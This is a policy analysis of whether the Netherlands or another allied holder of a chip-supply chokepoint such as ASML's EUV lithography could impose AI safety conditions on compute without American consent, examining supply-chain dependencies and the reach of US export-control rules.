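# Can an Allied Chokepoint Holder Attach Safety Conditions to AI Computing Power on Its Own?

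## The question and the chain of suppliers behind AI computing

Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI models. American firms design most of those chips and own most of the data centres, but companies in other countries carry out several of the steps in between. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the world's AI chips. Steps like these are chokepoints because buyers cannot replace them or work around them within a useful time. The governments that host them are allies or close partners of the United States. Could one of these governments, without American consent, make access to compute depend on safety commitments from AI developers, such as reporting large training runs or accepting outside tests?

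The idea appeals most to middle powers, meaning states with real economic or technical weight that are neither the United States nor China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition. It uses a narrower one, covering jurisdictions that host no frontier AI developer but still influence how others deploy and regulate AI. The Netherlands and Japan fit both definitions. Across the twenty jurisdictions mapped, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. These governments face models built by foreign companies, such as OpenAI, that they can neither license nor tax. The Dutch government does, however, license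 ASML's exports.

### From design software to AI developer

A modern chip has billions of transistors, and engineers lay them out with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what the chip must do into a layout that a factory can manufacture. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) counts three suppliers behind every advanced chip: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of the German group Siemens. Most of the big chip designers who buy this software are American too. Nvidia leads, Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, and Huawei does so in China. Most of these companies own no factory to make them and send their designs to TSMC.

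TSMC in turn depends on other companies' machines, above all for lithography. A lithography machine projects light through a mask, or reflects it off one, onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light hardens or softens the coating. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches what lies beneath, and repeats the process for the next layer. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features. The most capable deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines work at 193 nanometres and can produce chips down to the generation that the industry labels 7 nanometres, as Dylan explains in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nanometres and serve the generations from 5 nanometres down. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it relies on American parts. In DUV it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan, according to Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power*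 (2025).

Factories also need machines that deposit, etch and inspect material. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan among the main suppliers. Factories need materials too, from silicon wafers to gallium, and China produces almost all of the world's gallium.

TSMC fabricates nearly the entire global supply of AI chips, whoever designed them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The main company that doesn't rely on TSMC is Huawei, which built up a separate manufacturing chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. Huawei's chips made up roughly 6 per cent of the 2025 total.

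An AI processor also needs very fast memory right beside it. This high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips, and its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. TSMC then mounts the stacks next to the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory accounted for about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025. By then, all three makers had effectively sold out.

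Contract manufacturers put the finished chips into servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives the Taiwanese companies Hon Hai and Wistron as examples. The servers then go to data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, while Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips.

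AI developers are at the end of the chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the largest, all American: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use from cloud companies.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for most of these steps, using figures for 2025:

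| Step | Main firms | Home country | Leading share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | 74% (top three) |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | 86% |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | Several | 90% (top five) |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | 92% (all of Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | about 57% (top firm) |
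| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% |
| Cloud data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 63% (top three) |

The order of sales matters as much as the shares. ASML sells a machine to TSMC, TSMC sells chips to Nvidia, Nvidia's chips reach a cloud company through a server maker, and the cloud company rents computing time to OpenAI. ASML doesn't deal with OpenAI at any point in that sequence.

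### Licences, re-exports and the senior ally

Governments control this trade mainly through export licences. An export can be a good sent out of a country or an electronic transmission of software or technology, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's official summary of its rules on goods with both civil and military uses. An export licence, which EU law calls an authorisation, is a government's permission to export. An individual licence lets one exporter supply one end-user outside the EU for up to two years, while a global licence can cover several goods, countries and end-users. Either way, the applicant must tell the authorities who will use the good and for what, so licensing offices already consider the buyer as well as the exporter.

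Re-export means sending a good from the country that first imported it to a third country. If an American firm ships a machine to a Dutch dealer and the dealer sends it on to Taiwan, the second shipment is a re-export, and US rules still apply to it. Goods of US origin stay under those rules however many times someone resells them, according to *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export licensing office. Some goods made entirely abroad also fall under US rules. The foreign direct product rule, for example, can cover goods made with the help of US technology, software or equipment.

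The senior ally is the stronger partner in an alliance, which here is always the United States. The Netherlands, a junior ally, both cooperated with the United States and resisted it in 2026. In June its foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that the Dutch were lobbying Washington against a bill on ASML (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The bill would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. By late November Sjoerdsma was telling parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

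Think-tank advice to middle powers contains the same tension. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in one part of the supply chain as one of four routes to more control over AI, and treats ASML as a source of bargaining power for the Netherlands. But Chatham House warns that countries that align with a superpower have limited room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities shift.

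### Safety conditions and security conditions

A security condition is a requirement meant to keep a good away from a rival state or a military user. In September 2024 the Dutch government widened its licence requirement for DUV machines leaving the EU, citing the security risk that advanced chips can end up in weapons systems (ABC News, *The Dutch government is expanding export restrictions for processor chip machines*). Almost all existing controls on chips and chipmaking tools are security conditions, and most target China.

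A safety condition is a requirement about how companies develop or use AI, which a government or supplier attaches to the supply of a good. It might require reporting, outside testing or limits on training. In December 2025, PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, demanded a strict one at a protest of around 25 people in Amsterdam. It called on the Dutch government and ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, submit to checks by an independent commission and require the same of their own business customers. No allied government is known to have tried even a milder version. Evidence about how a safety condition would fare must therefore come largely from security controls, which differ from safety conditions in ways that limit the comparison.

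A security condition depends mainly on who the buyer is, which a licensing office can often establish before the goods leave, whereas a safety condition depends on how the chips are used for years afterwards, by people who may not have bought the machine. The grounds for the two can overlap. Schwab and colleagues list help with biological and chemical weapons and offensive cyber capability among the risks of general-purpose models, so a government could defend mandatory testing for these dangers as a security measure. Conditions are therefore better classified by what they demand. A licence that lets a friendly buyer have the machine provided that AI developers accept tests carries a safety condition, whatever grounds the minister cites.

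### Three senses of "independently"

A government can act independently in its legal authority, its motives or its ability to keep a policy in place, and the Dutch controls on DUV machines show how much its independence can differ among the three.

A government is legally independent when it can act on its own authority, without foreign approval. Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch foreign trade minister, claimed this independence in November 2022, while the United States was pressing for limits on ASML's sales to China: "We participate in these talks in a sovereign manner." The Netherlands introduced its own controls in 2023, and ASML had to apply to the Dutch government for licences.

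A government is independent in motive if it has its own reasons for acting and would have done the same unasked. The evidence for this kind of independence is much weaker. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both governments and concluded that the Dutch would not have imposed the controls on that timeline without American pressure. One former US official said the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". These are participants' recollections, and American negotiators may well remember their own pressure as decisive, but Dylan spoke to both sides.

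Staying power is the ability to keep a policy while the senior ally opposes it. The DUV controls provide little evidence of it, because Washington wanted them. If the Dutch devised a safety condition themselves, the motive would be theirs from the start, and the doubts would instead be about the law and, above all, staying power.

### The test condition and its five premises

As a hypothetical example, ASML applies to the Dutch government for a licence to ship a lithography machine to TSMC. The government grants it on the condition that the AI chips made with the machine go only to buyers who report large training runs and accept outside testing. This report calls that requirement the test condition.

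It requires far less than PauseAI demands, since nobody has to stop developing anything. "Large" could be defined by a threshold already in law. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

To comply, TSMC would have to bind Nvidia and its other customers, Nvidia would have to bind the cloud companies, and the cloud companies would have to bind OpenAI and Anthropic. Passing a condition down the chain from buyer to buyer is called flow-down. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes related measures for chipmaking equipment, including parts tracking, audits, factory inspections and due-diligence duties for firms further down the chain.

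For the Netherlands to impose the test condition without American consent, and make it work, five premises have to hold together:

1. Control. The Netherlands holds something irreplaceable, so that TSMC and the companies behind it cannot get an equivalent machine elsewhere, or manage without one, within a useful time.
2. Authority. Dutch and European law allows the government to attach a condition of this kind to an export licence.
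3. Reach. The condition binds AI developers, although they stand several sales away from the machine and mostly in another country.
4. No override. American law cannot cancel the condition, for instance by forbidding companies under US jurisdiction to comply with it.
5. Endurance. The Netherlands can bear the response, whether that comes as tariffs, withheld parts or pressure in some unrelated field such as defence, for as long as the policy needs to take effect.

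Authority here means legal independence. Staying power needs two premises because the United States could defeat the condition by legal means or, even if it is legally secure, by making it too expensive to keep. Motive is not on the list because the Dutch are assumed to want the test condition. The same premises apply to Japan, South Korea or any other holder, with its own product and laws in place of the Dutch ones.

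## What makes a chokepoint, and how one depends on another

Dylan sets three tests for whether a step in the supply chain is a chokepoint. A large market share is not enough. The step must have few substitutes, so a buyer who is refused has nowhere else to go. Barriers to entry must be high, so no new supplier can set up quickly. And the step must be hard to innovate around, so buyers cannot get the same result by another technique. The lack of substitutes hurts the buyer immediately, while the other two conditions determine how many years the harm lasts.

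Market share is easier to measure. Akimitsu compares the steps of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174, design software 2,030 and cloud computing 1,410.

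A buyer's options can be better or worse than these scores suggest. One company may hold 90 per cent of a market because it is the cheapest, even though rivals with idle factories could take over its orders within weeks. The score also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. In Akimitsu's data, the developers of frontier AI models score about 490 by company but more than 5,500 by country, because most of them are American or Chinese. For export controls, the count by country matters more because one government can bind every company on its territory.

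Akimitsu also shows why the threat from a chokepoint is usually refusal of supply rather than a higher price. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises that cost by θ per cent. Gallium is a negligible share of a chip's cost, so a chipmaker could pay several times the old price with little effect on its costs, but without gallium it could not make the chips that need it. A safety condition on a licence also works through refusal, because the buyer must accept the terms or go without.

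### How an EUV machine works

EUV light is hard to make and steer. In the light source, a laser fires at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across. It hits every droplet twice, heating the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius and turning it into a plasma (a gas of charged particles) that emits EUV light. ASML's latest commercial sources use 60,000 droplets a second.

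Air and glass both absorb this light, so the rest of the machine is a vacuum chamber with mirrors instead of the lenses used in older machines. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely engineered layers. One set gathers the light and directs it onto the mask, which reflects the circuit pattern, and another set projects the pattern onto the wafer. Whether the machine is profitable to use depends on its speed. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the current main model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor.

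A finished extreme ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 180 tonnes and travels in 40 containers. VerWey (2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*) counts 100,000 parts and reports that ASML makes only about 15 per cent of the machine. VerWey calls it "Dutch in name only", which goes too far, since only ASML knows how to make the parts work together. But the other 85 per cent often comes from outside the Netherlands.

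### EUV lithography against the three tests

ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so a buyer who could not get one would have to fall back on DUV and print each fine layer in several passes. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. At 5 nanometres, DUV might take as many as a hundred steps, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*. Each extra pass takes time and material and adds a chance of defects. Huawei accepts these drawbacks because it has no alternative, but TSMC, which now makes 2-nanometre chips, could not stay competitive that way. The fallback is mostly Dutch as well, since ASML has 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

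The history of EUV lithography shows how high the barriers to entry are. Canon and Nikon led the lithography market in the mid-1990s and worked on EUV for years, but Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. ASML ran short of cash, and in 2012 Intel agreed to put in $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC $1 billion each, to keep the work going. Samsung and TSMC did not ship the first products made with EUV until 2019. Some of the knowledge is also hard to write down. ASML stations engineers beside its machines in customers' factories, and some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle in the light source, can be learned only by doing them.

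ORF Middle East, a think tank, proposes that Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India build a competing machine together, with Japanese materials, Korean factories, Emirati money and Indian engineers. It expects the hardware programme to last a decade. The plan does not name a maker of EUV mirrors or light sources, the parts that have held up everyone else.

Most of the proposed workarounds have a known flaw. Nanoimprint lithography stamps the pattern into the wafer instead of projecting it with light, and Canon has invested in it persistently, but the stamps wear out too soon at such small sizes. Other techniques write with many electron beams or use materials that arrange themselves into patterns. Dylan finds that all of them face serious difficulties. Two American start-ups are taking different routes. insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025) reports that the US government invested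 150 million dollars in xLight, which wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it into ASML's machines. That would replace the light source but leave the rest of ASML's monopoly intact. Substrate is trying to build a whole lithography system that uses X-rays, and if it succeeded, the Dutch would lose control of this step. Low and colleagues consider Substrate's project one of the more speculative efforts.

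Confident predictions about lithography have a poor record. In 1997 SEMATECH, an American industry consortium, ranked the candidates to succeed DUV and put EUV fourth, behind techniques based on X-rays, electrons and ions. In 2005 a keynote speaker said that "no one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV". A rival to ASML could prove forecasters wrong in the same way. But EUV took more than twenty years to get from the laboratory to the factory, and a rival now at the prototype stage would probably need many years too.

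### The Chinese prototypes

China has the strongest reason to replace ASML. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* described a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Former ASML engineers had finished it in early 2025, partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines. It generated EUV light but had made no working chips, largely because the team could not get optics like those from Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026. The article also reports that Chinese companies aim to make about five ordinary DUV machines a year, while ASML makes 130.

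The latest announcement concerns only a light source. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt source and said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Commercial sources deliver several hundred watts. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years, but specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within ten. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suggested that such announcements might be meant to persuade Washington and its allies that their restrictions are futile.

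Low and colleagues offer the most explicit forecast. ASML needed 12 to 14 years to get from a prototype to large-scale commercial use, and they add that to the 2025 date of the Chinese prototype to get 2037 to 2039. One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China could move faster, because its engineers know which approaches worked and have hired people who built the original. AI may also speed up their research, though Low and colleagues call the size of that effect a large uncertainty. It could also take longer, because Chinese chipmakers have shown little interest in domestic lithography machines, and the suppliers behind those machines are weaker than ASML's were. The insiders' date of 2030 is compatible with the forecast, since it refers to working chips and not to volume production.

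These dates matter less for the test condition than they seem to, because the buyer there is TSMC, which doesn't need a Chinese machine as long as it can buy a Dutch one on tolerable terms. But a Dutch condition would not apply to a Chinese AI developer using Chinese chips, and the more such chips there were, the less of the world's compute the condition would cover.

A more immediate limit is that ASML has already delivered hundreds of EUV machines. Licensing new machines controls growth in capacity, but TSMC can keep using the ones it has. Those machines need spare parts and ASML's engineers, so a government could also restrict servicing, though that would be much harsher than attaching a condition to a new sale.

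### What ASML cannot make without others

The Dutch chokepoint is a nested dependency, meaning that it relies on inputs another country controls. The most exposed input is the light source, made by Cymer in San Diego. ASML offered to buy Cymer in 2012 for 2.5 billion dollars, after weak light had delayed ASML's machine for years. As Cymer's owner, ASML can direct the company, but only the US government has the legal power to stop shipments from California. How long a replacement would take depends on what ASML could carry over. An outsider starting from scratch would need about a decade, judging by the time ASML took to get from one watt of light in its 2010 prototype to factory use in 2019. ASML already has the designs and could in principle move production to Europe, but it would have to move or train the people, and US export rules cover technology as well as hardware. No published estimate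 exists of how long this would take. ASML's annual report warns that alternative capacity may not be available if one of its plants suffers a major disruption, so the move seems more likely to take years than months.

The German company Carl Zeiss SMT makes every mirror in the machine. It is ASML's only supplier of optics, under an exclusive arrangement, and ASML owns 24.9 per cent of it. If Zeiss stopped supplying for long, ASML says, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Zeiss has little reason to stop, because it makes EUV optics for nobody else. The German government could try to make it stop, but EU export licences cover goods leaving the EU, so Berlin would need another legal route to block deliveries to ASML in the Netherlands. The optics would take longer to replace than any other part. Zeiss was working on EUV optics by the mid-1990s, and the Chinese team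 with state money and former ASML staff is still stuck on them.

The laser that strikes the tin comes from another German company, Trumpf, which worked with Cymer to make the light source strong enough for factories. Berlin would face the same legal obstacle here. Nobody has published an estimate of how long it would take to replace the lasers, but Trumpf was already a leading laser maker before EUV. heise online's *Lithography systems* names Trumpf and Zeiss as the suppliers that limit how fast ASML can raise output, so ASML cannot get all it wants from them even when both cooperate fully.

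Dylan points out that the chips throughout ASML's equipment come from American designers who use American software. ASML also depends on some of its own American sites. HMI in San Jose makes the electron-beam tools that find defects in wafers, and the campus in Wilton, Connecticut, is ASML's largest research base outside Europe. Washington could withhold all of this. ASML might find European or Japanese chips for some functions, perhaps after a few years of redesign and testing, but their designers would almost certainly have used software under American control too.

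Printing with EUV also requires photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and mask blanks, the unpatterned plates from which factories make masks. Most of the photoresist suppliers VerWey lists are Japanese, including JSR, Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, as are both of the listed suppliers of mask blanks, AGC and Hoya. Japan could withhold these materials even from a factory that already has Dutch machines. Replacing them would probably be slow. Low and colleagues report that Chinese producers still supply less than 1 per cent of the photoresist that China uses for the two main older generations of DUV, and have barely started on photoresist for EUV.

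### The American patents

The dependence on the United States began with research that American taxpayers funded. In Japan, Hiroo Kinoshita of the telephone company NTT presented early images made with this kind of light in 1986. American scientists at AT&T's Bell Labs were pursuing the same idea. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, William Brinkman of Bell Labs later persuaded the US Department of Energy to fund programmes at its Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Budget cuts ended that funding in the mid-1990s. In 1997 Intel led the creation of a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed 250 million dollars to the laboratories and received the rights to the resulting inventions.

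The US government had required in the agreement that members use those inventions to benefit American manufacturing. In practice, it would not let the consortium license the technology to the Japanese companies that then led the market. The consortium's former head later wrote that this "prevented the development of a robust competitive environment". But Intel wanted a capable toolmaker and pushed for ASML, which joined in 1999. In return, ASML promised to build an American factory comparable to its Dutch one, to buy 55 per cent of the components of its future EUV machines from American suppliers, and to share what its European research programme had learned. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the last American maker of lithography machines and itself a member of the consortium. US officials approved the purchase only after a long security review, and they made ASML sell the group's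 precision optics subsidiary.

ASML's monopoly is therefore partly a result of American policy. The episode is one of the few cases in this supply chain where a government made access to a technology depend on what a company would do with it. The terms concerned jobs and sourcing, and the US government could ask for them because ASML needed the patents and had not yet built a product.

It is doubtful that the patents still give the United States much hold over ASML. Dylan notes that ASML makes its EUV machines under a Department of Energy licence and counts this among the company's ties to the United States. But an American patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and the consortium closed in 2004, so most of the original patents have expired or soon will, and ASML would not need to replace them. Washington could in theory have stopped ASML's EUV work in 2001 by withholding the licence.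 Today, refusing to let Cymer ship would do far more damage than withdrawing the licence. Contractual promises from 1999 may have outlived the patents, but a promise to buy American parts is a weaker tool than the ability to cut off their supply.

### Design software and the letters of May 2025

Design software looks like a weaker chokepoint than EUV on the first test. It has three main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and its index score is the same as that of a market with roughly five equal suppliers. If Cadence refused to supply a chip designer, the designer could switch to Synopsys, though it would have to retrain staff and convert years of files. None of the three companies could hold up the industry for long on its own.

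The US government can restrict sales by Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA because it has authority over all three. Siemens EDA belongs to a German group, but it grew out of Mentor Graphics, an Oregon company that Siemens bought in 2017, and much of its work remains in the United States. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security sent the three companies letters requiring a licence to sell their chip-design software to China. Siemens' letter was dated 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, just after publishing its quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts for the quarter and the year (Synopsys, 2025). Design & Reuse's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens resume EDA supply to China* (2025) reports that the letters amounted to an order to halt exports of tools and services.

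Siemens complied with Washington's instructions. *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), issued from Plano, Texas, on 3 July, announced that Siemens had "restored full access" to the affected software and technology and had resumed sales and support for Chinese customers, so it had previously cut them off. The bureau had withdrawn the restrictions on 2 July, when Synopsys (2025) also got notice that they were lifted with immediate effect. Design & Reuse suggests that the reversal may have come out of US-China trade talks in June, in which Washington reportedly agreed to ease several technology restrictions.

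The episode lasted 40 days, too short to test the barriers to entry by showing whether Chinese designers could have found or built replacements. It does show how quickly a government can use control of software. A supplier can withdraw access and support at once, while a lithography machine already in a factory keeps running. The order was also simple to carry out, because it depended on where the customer was rather than on what anyone did with the chips.

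### Owning a company and having authority over it

Siemens owned the software business throughout, but this gave the German government no say in the matter. Ownership is the right to appoint a company's managers and take its profits. Jurisdiction is a government's power to make rules that bind a company, its staff or its goods, with penalties for breaking them. A company's owners and the government with jurisdiction are often in the same country, as with Synopsys, which is American in both respects. In the supply chain behind AI chips they are often in different countries, and then the power to withhold the product depends on jurisdiction rather than ownership.

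Germany does not hold a chokepoint in chip design software, even though a German company owns one of the three leading suppliers. If the German government wanted to attach a safety condition to the software, it could order the parent company in Munich to run the subsidiary in a certain way. But a German export licence would not cover software that engineers write in the United States and send from there, because that software is not exported from Germany. If German and American orders conflicted, the staff in Oregon and Texas would still face American penalties. Customers who disliked the German terms could also move to Synopsys or Cadence, neither of which is under German authority.

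ASML bought Cymer to speed up development of the EUV light source. The purchase did that, but Cymer's plant stayed under American jurisdiction, as did HMI and the Wilton site. Dutch control over EUV therefore depends on the sites that Dutch officials can regulate, which are fewer than the sites ASML owns.

Jurisdiction can cover people as well as places. ASML's annual report lists American limits on the support that US citizens and residents may give to advanced Chinese factories, even for equipment that did not come from the United States. The company also reports that it is getting harder to obtain the American licences that let foreign nationals work on programmes with controlled US items. Two governments can have authority over the same machine, and ASML says it needs licences under both Dutch and American law for its EUV systems. American law can also apply to goods made abroad if they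 contain American content, which extends Washington's authority further.

### What each holder can stop

When several governments can each refuse, a machine ships only if all of them allow it. The Netherlands can block the finished machine, the United States the light source, and Japan the materials the machine needs to print. Germany could stop the mirrors if it found the legal means. None of them could produce a working machine without the others, not even the United States, which has the largest share of the veto points. If Washington held back Cymer's light sources to punish the Dutch, it would also cut off its own chip designers from new capacity at TSMC.

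ORF Middle East says that American parts give Washington a "regulatory veto" over Dutch exports. A veto is well suited to a security condition. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China by not licensing them, without needing anyone else to act. Refusal is not enough for the test condition, which is meant to let the machine and the chips through on certain terms. The light sources, mirrors and photoresist must all keep arriving, so the governments that control those supplies must at least tolerate the terms.

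The Dutch could still threaten refusal to get their terms accepted. Dylan judges that stopping EUV deliveries "would entail mutually assured destruction at best" and that the Netherlands would lose ASML's business. In the first months, TSMC would keep making chips on the machines it has, while ASML lost the income from every machine it did not ship. The harm to American companies would build up later, as the new factories they were counting on went without lithography machines. A Dutch government would have to hold its position through the early period, when it would be losing more than the people it was trying to persuade.

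## How American law reaches goods made abroad

The Dutch government can stop a lithography machine at its own border, but the United States sometimes has legal authority over the sale too. American export rules cover American-made goods abroad, such as the light source in an EUV machine, and some goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories. A machine built in the Netherlands or Japan can fall under these rules because it contains American parts (the de minimis rule) or because it was made using American technology (the foreign direct product rule). Whether the premise of no override holds depends on what Washington can do with this authority.

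The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes between being "subject to" the American rules, meaning that the bureau has authority over a good, and needing a licence for a particular shipment. A machine can be subject to the rules and still need no licence. The distinction matters for allies because some exemptions end American authority over a shipment, while others only waive the licence requirement.

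### American parts inside the machine

De minimis is a legal term for an amount too small to matter. To apply the rule, an exporter adds up the value of the controlled American parts and bundled software in a foreign-made machine and divides it by the machine's value. Controlled parts are those that would need an American licence if shipped to the same destination on their own. If the share is 25 per cent or less, the rule does not subject the machine to American export controls when it is shipped to most countries. For a few embargoed countries such as Iran, the threshold is 10 per cent. A Dutch machine worth 100 million dollars with 20 million dollars of controlled American parts would therefore be below the threshold for China and above it for Iran. The exporter must keep records of the calculation.

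For some goods the threshold is zero, so a single controlled part is enough. The bureau applies a zero threshold, for example, to foreign goods that contain certain American military parts and are bound for countries under a US arms embargo. In October 2023 it extended the zero threshold to a commercial machine made by an ally, the mid-range immersion DUV machine, when a factory will use it to make advanced logic chips (roughly the 16-nanometre generation and finer). This provision, section 734.4(a)(3), does not apply if the country that first exports the machine has that type of machine on its own export control list.

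The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) put the change into effect on 17 November 2023. Japan had added machines of this kind to its control list in July, so Japanese exporters were exempt from the start. The Dutch list began with a more capable ASML model, the NXT:2000i, and left out the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, so those two models came under American control. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, while ASML struggled with separate licensing requirements in two countries. Before November 2023 the de minimis rule probably did not cover these machines, since the bureau would have had little need for a zero threshold if American parts had already made up more than 25 per cent of them.

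### American technology behind the machine

The foreign direct product rule can apply to a machine that has no American parts. A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology or software. If a foreign company builds a machine from controlled American designs, the machine is a direct product of those designs. The rule can also cover goods from a foreign factory when equipment essential to the factory's production is a direct product of American technology.

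The foreign direct product rule is a family of more than ten rules, including versions for Russia, Iran and Chinese supercomputers. Each specifies a type of product, a link to American technology, and a destination or buyer. The bureau has authority over a shipment only if it meets all three conditions.

In December 2024 the bureau added two versions aimed at chipmaking in China. Both extended coverage to machines that merely contain something made in a factory with American-derived equipment. Suppose an American company designs an etching tool, a foundry in Taiwan uses it to make an ordinary controller chip, and a Dutch company puts the chip into a lithography machine. The lithography machine can then meet the technology test, even though no American company supplied any part of it.

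Almost all modern machines have this link. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from supply-chain data that American-derived tools are so common in chip factories that exporters can presume any chip was made with at least one. It therefore added a "red flag", a warning sign that an exporter must resolve before shipping, for any machine of a listed type that contains even one chip. An exporter who thinks a machine is outside the rule has to find out where its chips came from.

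### The equipment rule and the Footnote 5 rule

The version called the semiconductor manufacturing equipment rule covers the most advanced tools, including EUV machines, the best DUV machines, and some equipment for etching and depositing material. Any of the technology links described above can qualify. The destination must be Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and the exporter must know, or have reason to know, that the machine is going there. A shipment that meets all these tests is subject to American rules and normally needs an American licence.

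The bureau then waives the licence requirement for exporters in any of 33 named countries, provided that the exporter's ultimate parent company is not based in Macau or an embargoed country. The list includes the Netherlands, Japan and Germany but not South Korea or Taiwan. The bureau chose the listed countries because their governments belong to international export control arrangements and have the legal authority to control the key equipment themselves.

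The Footnote 5 rule targets particular buyers. It is named after a note on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. The bureau listed 16 entities with this note because it regarded them as involved, or likely to become involved, in China's effort to make advanced chips. The rule covers less advanced equipment than the equipment rule does, including the mid-range DUV machines, along with many parts. It applies when an exporter knows that the goods will go into something a Footnote 5 company makes, buys or orders, or that such a company is a party to the deal.

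A list of companies is easy to evade if an unlisted company can take over a listed company's factory. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extended the rule to any plant in Macau or an embargoed country that makes advanced logic or memory chips, whether or not its owner is on the list. The bureau also wrote into the regulations its power to notify individual companies that their foreign-made goods are covered. It can give notice by phone if it confirms in writing within two working days. According to the bureau, this power applies only to goods that already meet the terms of one of the foreign direct product rules.

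Exemptions from the Footnote 5 rule depend on where the goods leave from as well as where the company is based. A Dutch company shipping a mid-range DUV machine from the Netherlands needs no American licence under the rule, but it would need one to ship the same machine from a warehouse in Singapore. A Dutch-owned subsidiary would also need one to move a used machine from one Chinese owner to a Footnote 5 company elsewhere in China. ASML benefits from the exemption largely because it exports from Veldhoven.

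### How an ally escapes the American licence

Allies can free their exporters from these rules in two ways. Section 734.4(a)(3) requires only that the exporting country put the machine on its control list, not that it refuse any particular buyer. Under the equipment rule, a country that is not among the 33, such as South Korea, can free its exporters by adopting an "equivalent" control. The bureau defines this as listing the equipment and applying the same licence review policy as the United States.

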